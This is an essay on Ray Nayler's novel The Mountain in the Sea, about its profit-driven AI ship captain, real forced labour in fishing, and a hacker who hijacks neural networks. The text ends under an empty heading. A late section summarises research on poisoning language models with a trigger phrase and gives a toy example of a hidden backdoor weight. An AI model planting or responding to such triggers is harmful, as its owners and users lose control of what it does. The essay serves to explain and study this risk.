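# The AI fishing ship and the neural-network hacker in Ray Nayler's The Mountain in the Sea

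## The novel, its author and its three storylines

*The Mountain in the Sea* is a science fiction novel by the American and Canadian writer Ray Nayler. MCD, an imprint of Farrar, Straus and Giroux, published it in the United States on October 4, 2022, and it won the 2023 Locus Award for Best First Novel. Its main plot follows a marine biologist who tries to communicate with a community of octopuses off the coast of Vietnam. The other two plots concern artificial intelligence. In one, an AI captains a fishing ship with an enslaved crew; in the other, a hacker takes a job breaking into the mind of an android. All three are set in the same future, some decades from now, and a technology corporation named DIANIMA has a part in each.

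### Nayler's career

Nayler wrote fiction for most of his adult life while earning his living from other work. According to *Ray Nayler*, an April 2023 profile and interview in Locus, he earned a degree in modern literature at the University of California at Santa Cruz, served in the Peace Corps in Turkmenistan in 2003, and then held jobs with an educational exchange organisation in Russia and Central Asia. In 2010 he joined the US Foreign Service, which sent him to Vietnam, Kyrgyzstan, Azerbaijan and Kosovo. He moved back to the United States in 2022 and took a temporary assignment at the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration, where he advised its Marine Protected Areas Center on international matters.

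Nayler drew the novel's setting from his time in Vietnam, where he was environment, science, technology and health officer at the US consulate in Ho Chi Minh City from 2011 to 2013. In *Octopus's Garden* (2022), a pre-release interview in Publishers Weekly, he described a programme that brought American scientists to Con Dao, an archipelago off southern Vietnam, to teach young people to photograph wildlife and report poaching. He also started a campaign to save the dugong, a relative of the manatee, reasoning that people who first care about one appealing animal will then care about the whole sea. In Blue Labyrinths' *Octopuses, AI and the Future of the Nation State* (2023), he said he chose the octopus for the novel partly for the same reason.

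The book also draws on the islands' troubles. In *Learning the language*, an interview recorded in 2024, Nayler told the newsletter writer Andrew Liptak that overfishing, corruption and poor enforcement threatened the real national park. In the opening chapters, published in *Read an Excerpt From The Mountain in the Sea* (Nayler, 2022), a former dive-shop owner recalls boats that fished with cyanide and dynamite inside a conservation zone, and badly paid rangers who sold turtle eggs on the side.

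Nayler began the novel in 2019 and finished it in late 2020, so he had imagined his AI captain and his network hacker well before most readers had talked to a chatbot. His later books also concern minds and the systems around them. In *The Tusks of Extinction* (2024), a novella that won a Hugo Award, resurrected mammoths do not know how to live as mammoths, so a murdered elephant expert's stored mind is put into one of them to teach the rest. *Where the Axe Is Buried* (2025) is a thriller about rebellion in a near future of AI and authoritarian governments. *Palaces of the Crow* (2026) is set in the past and follows four young people who survive the Nazi occupation in the woods with the help of highly intelligent crows. The Shelf Awareness reviewer (2026) found in it an argument that mutual care is a better means of survival than individual strength.

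### The world of the novel

Today's countries have partly dissolved. Ho Chi Minh City belongs to an "Autonomous Trade Zone" full of corporate spies, Tibet is a Buddhist republic with real power, and characters speak of the former United States. Global corporations control most of the money, and climate change has done great damage. Fishing fleets have nearly emptied the seas, making it worth the risk to send a ship into protected waters.

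Automation is ordinary in this world. A pilotless aircraft flies the biologist to Con Dao, and a self-driving troop carrier collects her from the runway. Lonely people keep "point-fives", holographic companions that provide the feeling of a relationship with no awkward wishes of their own. The fan-written wiki TV Tropes sorts the novel's machines on a scale from predictive networks with no awareness, through point-fives and the robot monks known as automonks, to a fully self-aware android. The scale matters for reading the two AI plots because Nayler uses "AI" for both a ship's captain that calculates costs and a being that may deserve rights.

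Nayler divides the book into four parts with titles from philosophy and from biosemiotics, the study of life as an exchange of signs. "Qualia" are the felt qualities of experience, such as the redness of red. An "Umwelt" is the world as a particular species perceives it. "Semiosphere" is the whole realm of signs that living things share, and "Autopoiesis" is the process by which a living system keeps making itself. Between chapters, he places extracts from two invented books: *How Oceans Think*, by the biologist, and *Building Minds*, by the android's creator. Boothby (2025), in *Review of The Mountain in the Sea*, calls the novel closer to a treatise in fictional form than to the thriller advertised on the back cover.

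### Three storylines

The biologist is Dr. Ha Nguyen. DIANIMA has bought Con Dao, removed its inhabitants and closed it off. It brings Ha there to study octopuses that may have a language of symbols displayed on their skin. Two others share the research station, an abandoned hotel. Altantsetseg, a war veteran, guards the islands with a fleet of armed drones. Evrim, the team's leader, is an android and, in Nayler's words, "the only (allegedly) conscious being humankind had ever created". Evrim does not sleep or eat and never forgets anything. After riots and attacks on DIANIMA's offices, most governments outlawed Evrim and any more beings like Evrim. Ha slowly learns that she and Evrim are prisoners, since DIANIMA allows them no contact with the outside world.

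Eiko's story takes place at sea. Kidnappers seize the young programmer on the eve of a job interview with DIANIMA and sell him to the *Sea Wolf*, the AI-captained ship, where he works under armed human guards. His closest companion aboard is Son, a man from Con Dao. A diver's assistant also named Son appears in the first chapter; his employer lost touch with him when DIANIMA cleared the islands.

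Rustem, the third protagonist, is a hacker from Russia known for breaking into AI systems. A woman who hides her face behind a digital mask hires him to find a weakness in the most complicated mind he has ever seen, which turns out to be Evrim's. Reviewers disagree about whom she works for.

Nayler told Locus readers that the three plots come together, and they do, though hardly as they would in a conventional thriller. According to SuperSummary's *The Mountain in the Sea*, a chapter-by-chapter study guide, Rustem finds a hidden maintenance portal through which an outsider could control Evrim, and destroys it so that nobody can. He and Evrim meet only in a vision of an Istanbul café, which Evrim experiences from Con Dao. According to the wiki, too, Rustem refuses to complete the job.

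Eiko reaches Con Dao through Son's plan to lure the *Sea Wolf* across the islands' defended perimeter. The plan works, and Altantsetseg's drones sink the ship and shoot most of the crew in the water. The octopuses seem to take the battle for an attack on themselves. They come ashore, wreck equipment and kill Evrim's creator, Dr. Arnkatla Mínervudóttir-Chan, who also runs DIANIMA. Altantsetseg then reveals that she is an agent of the Tibetan republic, which takes the islands under its protection. Eiko and Son reach the beach in a life raft, and on the raft Eiko finds a stamp that identifies the fishing company as a DIANIMA subsidiary.

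That stamp joins the two AI plots more firmly than any meeting between characters. Eiko had wanted to work for the firm that indirectly owned the ship that enslaved him, and the same firm had built the mind that Rustem entered. Gourlay, in *The Mountain in the Sea by Ray Nayler*, a review for a diving magazine, nevertheless judged that the storylines mostly develop separately. Nothing Rustem does changes what happens on the ship, and Eiko never hears of him. For most of the book, a reader can treat each story as a separate case.

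### Neural networks and objectives

Two technical ideas lie behind these cases. A neural network is a computing system made of many simple connected units. Each unit takes in several numbers, multiplies each by a "weight" that sets how much that input counts, adds up the results and passes the total through a fixed function. In symbols, with inputs x₁, x₂ and so on, weights w₁, w₂ and so on, and a constant b, the unit computes

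output = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b).

The output becomes an input for other units. One unit can do very little, but a network with millions or billions of weights can recognise a face or write a paragraph.

Engineers set those weights by training the network rather than writing them by hand. To teach a network to tell tuna from dolphins in photographs, they start with random weights, show it a labelled picture and measure how far its answer is from the label. An algorithm then adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. After many pictures, the network usually gets the answer right, even on pictures that were not used in training. The network stores what it has learned in an enormous table of numbers, and even its makers may be unable to tell which of them represent "dolphin". Anyone who wants to steer such a system from outside has the same difficulty, including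 Rustem, who does this for a living in Nayler's novel.

An objective is the quantity that an automated system is built to maximise or minimise. In the photograph example it is the error, which training reduces. For a system that plans voyages it might be profit. Suppose a ship's computer compares two plans. The first brings in fish worth $500,000, costs $300,000 and leaves the crew rested. The second brings in $560,000, costs $320,000 and leaves the crew exhausted and hurt. The computer scores the plans at $200,000 and $240,000 and picks the second. This choice requires no malice, because the crew's condition affects the score only if an injury would reduce the catch or raise the costs. To get a different choice, someone has to put a price on injuries or forbid plans that cause them.

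The *Sea Wolf* works on roughly this principle. *Gary K. Wolfe Reviews The Mountain in the Sea by Ray Nayler* (Wolfe, 2022) describes the ship's AI as treating the lives of the enslaved as data points in a profit algorithm. The machine Eiko suffers under does what its owners set it to do, while Rustem's employer wants to make one act in a way its makers never intended.

### How the reading of the book changed

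In the Blue Labyrinths interview, Nayler recalled how the novel's reception changed. In October 2022 it was "entirely a book about octopuses", he said, and the disappointed readers were those who wanted more octopus. OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022, and by January 2023, according to Nayler, the novel had become a book about artificial intelligence. He cited a favourable review in *New Scientist*, three or four pages long by his recollection, that never mentioned the octopus.

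The early publicity supports his account. Szremski (2022), in *The Mountain in the Sea*, reports that the publisher was pitching the novel as "The Great Octopus Novel", and the publisher's summary above the excerpt from the opening chapters doesn't mention Eiko or Rustem. But the first reviewers noticed the AI. Szremski, writing three days after publication, described DIANIMA as a company chiefly concerned with producing AI. Wolfe wrote in *Locus*'s October 2022 issue that the book could at times seem like a novel about the ethics of artificial intelligence grafted onto another about talking to octopuses. Cosmic Log's *What octopus intelligence teaches us about AI and aliens* (2022), which appeared on the novel's publication day, joined the two subjects in its headline.

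It is also unclear whether the *New Scientist* piece was about AI in the sense that ChatGPT had made familiar. In the passage quoted by the bookseller World of Books, the reviewer credits Nayler with finally making the "hard problem" of consciousness, the puzzle of why there is any inner experience at all, comprehensible. That problem concerns octopuses as much as androids. Boothby, reviewing the novel for science fiction scholars in 2025, still put animal communication at the centre and called the stories of Eiko and Rustem side plots. Nayler's account is therefore best read as describing a change in emphasis. The AI material was obvious from the start, and the events of that winter gave many more people a reason to pay attention to it.

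### Predication and prediction

Nayler resists treating The Mountain in the Sea as a forecast, although it seems to have anticipated the news. "Science fiction is not about prediction, it's about predication," he told Blue Labyrinths. He uses "predication" to mean basing a different world on some change from our own and working out the consequences. The change need not be technological. In an alternate history, it may be that somebody dies at the wrong moment or is never born. Nayler calls his novel's setting "an alternate history of the future".

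He was talking about nation states. His work in Kosovo and Afghanistan had persuaded him that they are recent inventions that people mistake for permanent ones, and he wanted to imagine them gone and see what might replace them. He is quite certain that people will one day organise themselves differently. The novel's trade zones and corporate territories are one possible arrangement, and he does not claim that they are the likely one.

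The fair test of a predication like *The Mountain in the Sea* is whether the consequences follow from the premise. Given a ship's computer that counts only profit, an empty sea and no effective law, would people aboard be treated as Eiko is? A reader who answers yes has learned something about objectives, however likely such a ship is. A forecast fails if the event does not happen, but the novel would not be refuted if no AI had captained a slave ship by 2060. The plot is also not evidence of how likely such a ship is, because Nayler chose both the premise and its consequences.

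Nayler changes the states, the oceans, the machines and the octopuses all at once, which weakens the method here because it is hard to tell which change causes which harm. He also doesn't limit himself to pure supposition. He told *Locus* that science fiction is a structure for questions about the human condition, about what is going on now and about "the places that we're headed". The last phrase can be read as allowing for warning, if not prediction.

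According to SuperSummary, Nayler has said in interviews that the AI captain is the only science-fictional element in Eiko's story. Forced labour on fishing vessels already exists, so readers can compare Nayler's one addition with known facts and consider what it would change. Readers must take more of Rustem's story on trust. Hackers do attack neural networks, but Rustem's target, Evrim, is a conscious android with perfect recall, composed from the minds of several people, and what he can do to Evrim depends on how Nayler imagined such a mind to work.

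## The AI-captained fishing ship and its enslaved crew

Kidnappers catch Eiko after he moves from Japan to the Ho Chi Minh trade zone. According to SuperSummary, someone drugs him at a brothel. Szremski writes that one of DIANIMA's own drones drugs him, but when the journalist Chris Hedges described the brothel version in an interview for The Real News Network, Nayler did not correct him. Son, another captive, has accepted DIANIMA's compensation for leaving Con Dao and is looking for diving jobs in the port of Vung Tau when someone drugs him in a bar.

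Eiko comes to regard his captivity as a punishment for not caring about the girls at the brothel, whom traffickers had probably been exploiting too.

### Who does what aboard

The AI captain has no body and runs from a wheelhouse with opaque, hardened glass and a steel-plated door that nobody on board can open. According to SciFi Mind's review, it controls the steering and the factory, using sea charts, market data and profit margins, and its sensors pick up the crew's conversations everywhere on the ship. It also controls the food. Eight human guards patrol the decks and carry out the violence, while the captives catch and process the fish.

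Thomas, a prisoner who later falls overboard and dies, explains the captain to Eiko in one sentence: "It follows the fish and the profit."

Robots used to do the captives' work. People replaced them because the robots were expensive and, according to TV Tropes, were damaged by water. *I'd Like To Be* (Nicoll, 2023) describes humans in the novel as only slightly cheaper than new machinery. Nayler marks the replacement with the word "Robotic" when Eiko watches a processing shift whose movements waste no energy.

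It is less clear who made this choice. TV Tropes credits ships like the *Sea Wolf* with working out that slaves cost less, which would mean that the owners asked for profit and the AI arrived at slavery. SuperSummary holds people responsible for programming the system to carry out their own greed more efficiently, which would mean that the owners wanted slavery and automated its management. The plot fits either reading, and in both, someone ashore drugged Eiko and took the money.

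### Resistance and the ship's response

Eiko first resists by remembering. He uses a memory palace, an old technique in which a person imagines a building and stores facts in its rooms. His is a Japanese inn, the Minaguchi-ya, where he keeps his memories of Thomas, the guards' names, and the layout of the ship. The ship is full of microphones, but its sensors cannot detect what he stores there.

Then the captives revolt and kill the guards, but they can't reach the AI captain behind its steel door. According to SuperSummary, the AI stops feeding the men and locks them out of the controls, so they can't steer for land and eventually go back to fishing. Indra, who led the mutiny, jumps to his death.

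The guards were never essential, because the AI can control the crew through the food and the helm. Eiko, a captive himself, then takes over the guards' job in exchange for extra food. With the men on half rations and Son close to death, he stands at the wheelhouse door and argues that better-fed men will catch more fish. When that fails, he pleads again and promises to kill any crew member who disobeys. That evening, according to SuperSummary, the system issues a double ration and medicine.

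Son finds a better method: he remarks within range of the sensors how easy illegal fishing must be around Con Dao now that the islands are empty. The ship changes course toward the islands and the drones that guard them. Son has none of the hacker Rustem's skills, but he can manipulate the ship because the system that monitors everything its captives say in order to control them also takes in whatever they want it to hear. The rest of the crew die as a result, and Eiko turns on Son for knowingly leading them there.

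As the ship sinks, a life raft surfaces beside the two survivors. Eiko wonders whether the AI has shown them mercy, and he feels some pity for it, sealed in its wheelhouse underwater. Nayler leaves the question open. Real ships carry rafts that release automatically at a set water pressure, so this one could have surfaced without any action by the AI.

### The debt to Jack London

Somebody has stencilled "Wolf Larsen" on the wheelhouse door as a joke. Larsen is the captain in Jack London's *The Sea-Wolf* (1904), and Nayler also takes the ship's name from that novel. Larsen picks up London's narrator, the literary critic Humphrey Van Weyden, after a collision at sea, refuses to put him ashore and makes him work aboard a seal-hunting schooner. Two of the crew, Johnson and Leach, try to overthrow Larsen and fail. EBSCO's *The Sea-Wolf* (2021) treats the failed attempt as a sign of how oppressive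 the ship is.

Nayler borrows the educated man forced into labour, the failed mutiny and the captain's philosophy from London's book. Larsen argues from supply and demand that "life is the cheapest thing in the world". He holds this as a conviction, and he reads, boasts and enjoys an argument, whereas Nayler's ship applies the idea as a procedure. Van Weyden can study Larsen's moods and learn when to avoid him, but Eiko has only a door to talk to, and his only argument that has any effect is about output.

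### An objective that works as intended

The AI on the *Sea Wolf* cuts rations when the men stop working and raises them when it has reason to expect more fish. Both decisions serve its objective, and nothing on the ship is malfunctioning. A short calculation with invented numbers shows how such a system could arrive at slavery.

Suppose a processing machine costs $50 a day, of which $30 is its purchase price spread over its working life and $20 is repairs. A captive who does the same work costs $40 a day, of which $5 is the trafficker's price spread over a 200-day voyage, $5 is food and $30 is a share of the cost of the guards. A computer told to minimise cost picks the captive and saves $10 a day. Like the earlier comparison of two voyages, this calculation leaves out the harm to the captive.

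Now suppose the law imposes a fine of $100,000 for each captive found aboard. If the chance of getting caught on a voyage is p, the expected fine is p × $100,000, and spreading it over 200 days gives

daily cost of a captive = $40 + $500 × p.

| Situation | Machine | Captive | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | $50 | $40 | Captive |
| Fine, 1% chance of getting caught | $50 | $45 | Captive |
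| Fine, 5% chance of getting caught | $50 | $65 | Machine |
| Program excludes forced labour | $50 | Not available | Machine |

The choice changes at a 2% chance. Below that, slavery still pays despite being illegal, because a system that only minimises cost treats a legal ban as an expense. In the last row, the ban is part of the program itself, so no saving can outweigh it. The choice is then between the machine and a free worker, who might cost $70 a day including wages and insurance.

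Even that rule depends on someone telling the computer which workers are forced, and an owner who hires through an agency and asks no questions can leave that information out. Buyers can help by making coercion less profitable. Experts cited in Eco-Business' *New treaty strengthens protections for Indonesia's fishing crews* think stronger labour standards could make Indonesia's seafood more credible in markets with strict sustainability requirements, and an owner who could lose those markets risks more than a fine.

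The same sum puts the mutiny in a grim light. Once the guards are dead, a captive costs $10 a day instead of $40.

### Forced labour on real ships

Nayler told Hedges that he based most of this storyline on research into trafficking in the fishing industry and interviews with its victims. He had also dealt with the issue in his consular job in Vietnam. He said that, apart from the AI captain, the conditions are real, and that thousands of people now endure guards, freezing quarters below deck, too little food and confinement in port. He allowed himself "a little bit of invention" in making Eiko middle class, since most victims are poor. He may have taken the idea from London's shipwrecked critic, though he does not mention that character to Hedges.

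*Global Estimates of Modern Slavery*, a report by the UN's International Labour Organization (ILO), the human rights group Walk Free and the International Organization for Migration, estimates that 128,000 fishers were in forced labour worldwide in 2021. The report describes this figure as much too low, because interviewers can seldom reach men at sea, the men may fear reprisals if they talk, and relatives at home often know little about conditions aboard.

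The ILO's newer study, launched in February 2026, covers one region in more detail. Its interviewers spoke to 1,262 people from Cambodia, Indonesia, Myanmar and Vietnam who had worked in fishing or seafood processing in China, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan or Thailand. They counted a job as forced labour if the person worked involuntarily and a threat or penalty kept them from leaving. In his summary of the results, *Few Safe Harbors* (2026), Benjamin Harkins of the ILO reports that 20% of the fishers were in forced labour, against 0.4% of the seafood processing workers. Among fishers on ships that normally stayed out for six months or more, the share was 34%. Fishers worked an average of about 94 hours a week.

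The gap between fishers and processing workers fits Nayler's premise. Isolation seems to matter a great deal, and the *Sea Wolf* is a seafood factory moved out to sea, where workers are far more isolated. But the percentages describe only the migrants surveyed and can't be extrapolated to the whole industry. *Forced labour evident in the Southeast Asian fishing sector*, by Rapid Asia, the firm that carried out the survey, explains that the respondents had returned home. The survey therefore leaves out anyone still trapped and anyone who died. It also leaves out citizens fishing in their own countries' waters. Ford and Palmer (2025), in *Reframing exploitation*, criticise international campaigns against "seafood slavery" for overlooking the same group.

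These studies also qualify Nayler's statement that only the captain is new. Debt is a more common trap than the drugged drink used for kidnapping in the novel. In the ILO survey, 61% had gone into debt, and half said that their employers had kept their identity documents. *Global Estimates* describes recruiters who demand a "runaway guarantee", a deposit that a fisher forfeits by leaving early. Such measures help keep fishers from leaving, much as the armed guards do in the novel. The report strongly supports Nayler on another point, naming the collapse of fish stocks as a cause of forced labour because ships must spend more to catch less and owners pass the pressure on to their crews.

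In the best-known documented case, which is as bad as anything on the *Sea Wolf*, Associated Press journalists exposed systematic forced labour in Southeast Asian fishing fleets. Over 2,000 captives went free as a result, including men whose captors had locked them in cages. Mongabay's *New abuse allegations hit China ghost ships in Indonesia waters* (2024) mentions that investigation while reporting a newer incident, in which crew members abandoned the *Run Zeng 03*. A passing fishing boat rescued most of them, and villagers later buried the headless body of another crew member.

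### Whether the AI matters

No AI commanded any of those ships, so a reader may fairly ask what Nayler's AI captain adds. Eco-Business' *Labour abuse is seafood's hidden cost*, written by four experts, calls workers' suffering an integral part of the fisheries system. Abuse can also spread through a fleet without software. Mongabay's *Worked to death* (2021) draws on interviews with 24 Indonesian deckhands from 14 ships, about 40% of the known fleet of a single Chinese tuna company.

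A human captain may even be worse than an AI in some ways. The Outlaw Ocean Project describes a real trawler captain, Shin, whose former crew remembered him as an angry man who often screamed and usually had a bottle of clear liquid with him. Below deck, more than a dozen men with knives and circular saws stood at a conveyor belt they called the "slime line". A machine designed only to maximize profit would not lose its temper, and might calculate that exhausting men who work with saws reduces profit. In the ILO survey, 64% of those working more than 20 hours a day had serious injuries, compared with 20% of those working eight or less. Whether a profit-seeking captain would shorten the shifts depends on how much it costs to replace a worker, and replacements are cheap on the *Sea Wolf*.

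The AI captain reduces the captives' chance of escape. A crew can bribe, frighten or overpower a human captain, and a court can imprison one. After a successful mutiny against a human captain, someone can turn the ship towards land. Eiko's crew wins its fight but gains nothing, because it can't reach the AI that controls the ship. The objection is right about where slavery at sea comes from, but it doesn't account for this difference.

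An AI captain also weakens accountability, which is already weak. The University of Auckland's *Necropolitics and the perils of migrant fishers* (2026) presents research on 55 Indonesian fishers who died or disappeared on East Asian distant-water vessels between 2015 and 2022. In 15 cases, no cause of death had been reported. Investigators can at least question a human captain about such a death, but with an AI captain they would need its records, which the owner would probably hold.

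### Automation turned upside down

The novelist Eliot Peper, interviewing Nayler for his newsletter, pointed out that people usually imagine automation as machines doing the grunt work so that humans don't have to. He said the *Sea Wolf* inverts this and compared it to the way algorithms already shape human behaviour. Nayler answered with his general view of technology and did not address the comparison.

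The ship involves two reversals. The first is economic, with people replacing robots, which Smus describes in his reading notes as a wave of automation running backwards. The second is a reversal of rank, in which the machine gives the orders and the people do the manual work, and it is much easier to find today.

In *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It* (2025), Reuben Binns, Jake Stein and colleagues studied Uber's software, which decides which driver to offer a trip and how much to pay for it. Working with drivers and union organisers, they collected records of 1.5 million trips by 258 drivers in the United Kingdom and compared the periods before and after Uber introduced dynamic pricing, which varies fares and pay from trip to trip. Afterwards, drivers earned less and waited longer for jobs, their pay became harder to predict, and Uber kept a larger share.

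Peper's comparison accurately describes who decides and who does the work. The study also shows such a system moving money from workers to the company without any sign of a fault. It is weaker evidence about cause, because other things changed in the same period and drivers who share their data with a union project may not be typical. The comparison is much weaker on coercion, since an Uber driver can switch off the app and look for other work, however bad the alternatives, whereas Eiko's captain controls whether he eats. IPES-Food's *Food work* (2026) lists digital technologies and insecure work among six forces that worsen the exploitation of food workers, but insecure work and forced labour are different conditions.

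### Cheaper robots and crewless ships

Cheaper robots could offer the captives a way out. In the invented sum, the computer would choose a machine if its cost fell from $50 a day to $35. Robots are improving quickly, and carmakers including Mercedes-Benz are trialling humanoid ones in their factories. Those factories are dry and have level floors, while a trawler's factory has salt water, a tilting deck and slippery fish of uneven size. Engineers may solve those problems, but a trial in a car factory doesn't show that they have, or that the resulting robot would be cheap.

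Technology for steering ships without people is further along. In 2022 the *Mayflower Autonomous Ship*, a small research vessel, crossed from England to North America with nobody aboard, after a stop for repairs. In 2025 the US defence research agency DARPA christened *Defiant*, a 55-metre ship designed with no accommodation for people. Under a timetable the International Maritime Organization set in 2025, binding international rules for autonomous ships would take effect in 2032. Neither the *Mayflower* nor *Defiant* has to haul nets or gut fish, so Nayler's combination of an automated captain and human deckhands matches the order in which the technology is arriving, though it looks like satire.

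If robots became cheap enough, owners would have less reason to buy new captives. That would be a real gain, but a profit objective would not require the ship to take its existing captives home. Captives can also get cheaper, as they do in the invented calculation when the guards die. In the novel, the ship once had robots, but its operators went back to using people when prices shifted. They could do so again after any later shift as long as forced labour remained an option.

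## Rustem and the manipulation of neural networks

The captives on the *Sea Wolf* cannot change the ship's course even after killing their guards, whereas Rustem takes over ships from a curtained alcove in a café. According to Rich Horton's *Review: The Mountain in the Sea* (2022), he specialises in breaking into AI systems for mysterious backers and making the systems act against their owners' wishes, often with fatal results.

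*Hora v mori*, the novel's Slovak translation (Nayler, 2024), describes two killings carried out with hacked machines. Someone took over an autonomous freighter in the Sea of Marmara and rammed it into a yacht, killing a Moscow oligarch. A year later, someone made a maintenance robot in a Qatari skyscraper push an Iranian businessman over a railing thirty metres above a stone floor. When a new client brings up both deaths, Rustem admits nothing and says he has heard that nobody found evidence of tampering. Privately, he thinks the deaths of the yacht's crew and the oligarch's newest wife are a pity, but he believes a few innocent people sometimes have to die, and he considers the robot job perfect.

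Rustem grew up in a one-room flat with parents who never stopped arguing, and he learned to hack on rented terminals in a mouldy basement. He couldn't afford virtual reality or three-dimensional models, so he learned to build a model of a network in his head and explore it until he found a back door, a way in that avoids the normal controls. According to SuperSummary, he pictures networks as ancient, unmapped cities. Eiko's imaginary inn takes similar concentration, but its purpose is to keep something from a machine rather than to get into one.

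### From the commission to Evrim

The client gives Rustem an expensive terminal showing part of a network. He spends half an hour on the first twenty screens, then tells her he doesn't think the job is possible. He says one corner of the first screen could hold the AIs of five hundred freighters. She asks whether the best in the business, someone who goes by the name of the nineteenth-century Russian anarchist Bakunin, could do it. Rustem replies that such a person would want half of a very large fee as insurance, and that she might as well throw the money out of the window. She leaves the terminal with him anyway.

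Nayler told Hedges that Rustem at first sees only an AI system. The target becomes clearer in Istanbul, where the client takes him to meet a scientist named Deniz. DIANIMA used Deniz's connectome, the map of a brain's connections, to develop Evrim. According to SuperSummary, Rustem is to interview Deniz for "signposts" to Evrim's mind, because DIANIMA guards the system too heavily for anyone to get closer. The client then tells Rustem that he can't go home and that Aynur, the woman he had been seeing in Astrakhan, is dead.

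An older man, never named, questions Rustem in a building that may be a prison and tells him that a human mind can be corrupted as easily as an artificial one. The remark makes Rustem see himself as a weapon that other people have been aiming. When he finds the maintenance portal into Evrim, he goes back to the man and says that he won't give it to Aynur's killers, although he expects to die for refusing. According to SuperSummary, Nayler said in a 2023 video interview that he kept the man ambiguous so that the character could stand for Rustem's conscience.

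Rustem meets the client once more, on a ferry. He has locked her terminal with the password "evolution", the meaning of Evrim's name in Turkish. Then a drone he has hacked dives at her and knocks her over the railing to her death. The killing closely resembles the one in Qatar. Rustem has given up this commission, but he still kills by taking over a machine, so the change in him is narrower than his speech about conscience suggests.

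### Who employs him

Boothby writes that a rival corporation hired Rustem. Szremski describes his employer as a nebulous "ecofascist animal-rights cult" that wants to destroy DIANIMA's operations from the inside. Speculiction's *Review of The Mountain in the Sea by Ray Nayler* (2022) mentions only a mysterious and extremely rich buyer. The client seems to be the masked woman who questions a former dive-shop owner in the opening chapter. He assumes she works for DIANIMA, then realises she never said so and decides she could equally be from a competitor.

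The details of the plot don't settle the matter, though they fit Szremski's version slightly better. According to TV Tropes, the job was to make Evrim destroy both Evrim and the research station. A commercial rival might do that to cripple DIANIMA, but it would also wreck research it could have stolen. On the ferry, when Rustem accuses the client of wanting to weaponise Evrim, she answers that Evrim is a monster, which sounds more like conviction than business. Still, a company can employ people with convictions, and SuperSummary's account of the scene doesn't name an employer.

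### Control without ownership

In both of Rustem's earlier killings, the machine's owner kept legal ownership of it but lost control. Rustem didn't need a crew for the freighter or an assassin in the skyscraper, because the network was already connected to an engine or a pair of arms, and whoever could steer the network could use them. Shipping, cleaning and defence are all automated in the novel's world, so the same skill gives access to all three.

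The owners also failed to realise what had happened. Rustem tells the client that autonomous freighters are always having some problem, but thinks to himself that they mostly have problems when somebody causes them. Ordinary malfunctions make his sabotage harder to detect. Suppose, with invented numbers, that faults cause 200 collisions a year and sabotage causes two. An investigator who finds no trace of tampering has about a 1% chance (2 in 202) of looking at a murder, and will reasonably blame a fault. If engineers cut the faults to two a year, the chance rises to 50%. Making the machines more reliable would therefore help expose attacks as well as prevent accidents.

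Testing a network may not reveal the problem either. Take one unit in a ship's steering network, of the kind described earlier, and suppose that it adds up

4 × (obstacle ahead) − 10 × (secret signal) − 2

and turns the ship whenever the total is above zero. Each item in brackets is 1 if present and 0 if absent. With an obstacle and no signal, the total is 2 and the ship turns. With both, it is −8 and the ship holds its course into the obstacle. An inspector could run a million trials without the signal and get the right answer every time, because the −10 has no effect until the signal appears.

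### Real research on hidden behaviour

Researchers call a concealed response like this a backdoor, and an attacker can plant one without breaking in. Large language models learn from enormous amounts of text, much of it from the public internet, where anyone can publish. *A small number of samples can poison LLMs of any size*, published in October 2025 by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, examined how much of that text an attacker would have to control. The researchers trained models of four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text. These documents taught a model to produce gibberish whenever a trigger phrase appeared.

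A hundred documents did not work reliably, but 250 did at every size. The researchers had given the larger models more to read, in proportion to their size, so the 13-billion-parameter model saw more than twenty times as much clean text as the smallest one. Many people had expected an attacker to need a fixed percentage of the training text. Instead, the number of documents needed stayed roughly constant. For the largest model, the 250 documents came to about 420,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) out of some 260 billion:

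420,000 ÷ 260,000,000,000 ≈ 0.00016%.

The experiment supports Nayler's idea that a network can work normally while still responding to a stranger's signal. It doesn't show that anyone could crash a ship this way. Producing gibberish is harmless and easy to measure, and the researchers left open whether the result would hold for much larger models or more complicated behaviour. An attacker would also have to get the documents past any filters and into the training data.

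Rustem works on a finished network and succeeds because he understands it, whereas a poisoner acts before the network is finished and needn't understand its insides. Rustem's work is therefore closer to interpretability, the branch of AI research that tries to work out what the numbers inside a network mean.

According to Anthropic's *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (November 2026), a single neuron, or unit, rarely contributes two unrelated concepts at once. For years, the usual view in the field was that a neuron tends to mix several unrelated concepts, so reading a network one neuron at a time would produce nonsense. If the paper is right, the networks Rustem pictures as cities may be easier to read neuron by neuron than most experts thought when Nayler was writing.

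But knowing what a neuron stands for is only a start, because behaviour comes from vast numbers of neurons acting together. No one could do this in their head, either. A person reading one parameter a second without sleep would need about 412 years to get through the 13-billion-parameter model in the poisoning experiment, and Evrim is supposed to be far more complex than anything Rustem has seen. TV Tropes files his chapters under "Hollywood Hacking" with a reservation. It is sensible for a hacker to look for an entrance the developers left behind, but Nayler describes the search in visual and architectural terms that have little to do with the real process. Nayler also invented the interview with Deniz and the single portal that gives control of an entire mind.

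### Nagel's question

About a third of the way through the novel, Rustem brings up "What Is It Like to Be a Bat?", a 1974 essay by the American philosopher Thomas Nagel. Nagel defines a creature as conscious if there is something it is like, for the creature itself, to be that creature. He chose bats because they are close enough to us that most people believe they have experiences, yet they find their way by echoes, a sense that humans lack. He argues that imagining himself hanging upside down and catching insects in his mouth tells him only what it would be like for him to behave as a bat does.

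Nagel argues that scientific descriptions improve as they depend less on any one point of view. A creature with no eyes, for example, could still learn the physics of lightning. But an experience exists only from a point of view, so a complete account of a bat's brain might leave out what it is like to be a bat. Nagel concludes that we don't yet understand how minds could be physical, not that they aren't.

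Rustem is well placed to raise this because his living depends on knowing networks from the inside. Boothby connects Nagel's essay with the Umwelt and the octopuses, but it applies just as well to Evrim. The epigraph to Rustem's first chapter is a boast by Evrim's creator that neuroscience can now rebuild the whole castle of a dead mind, down to every scheme that passed through its courtiers' heads. If Nagel is right, Rustem could trace every connection in such a mind and still not know what it is like to be that mind, or whether it has any experience at all.

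Rustem never solves this problem. His change of heart comes partly on a tram, where he is struck by the thought that every passenger is as alive as he is, with a life that matters as much to them as his does to him. He still has no proof of this, but he stops treating the lack of proof as a reason not to care about them, or about Evrim.

### Hacking a tool and hacking a mind

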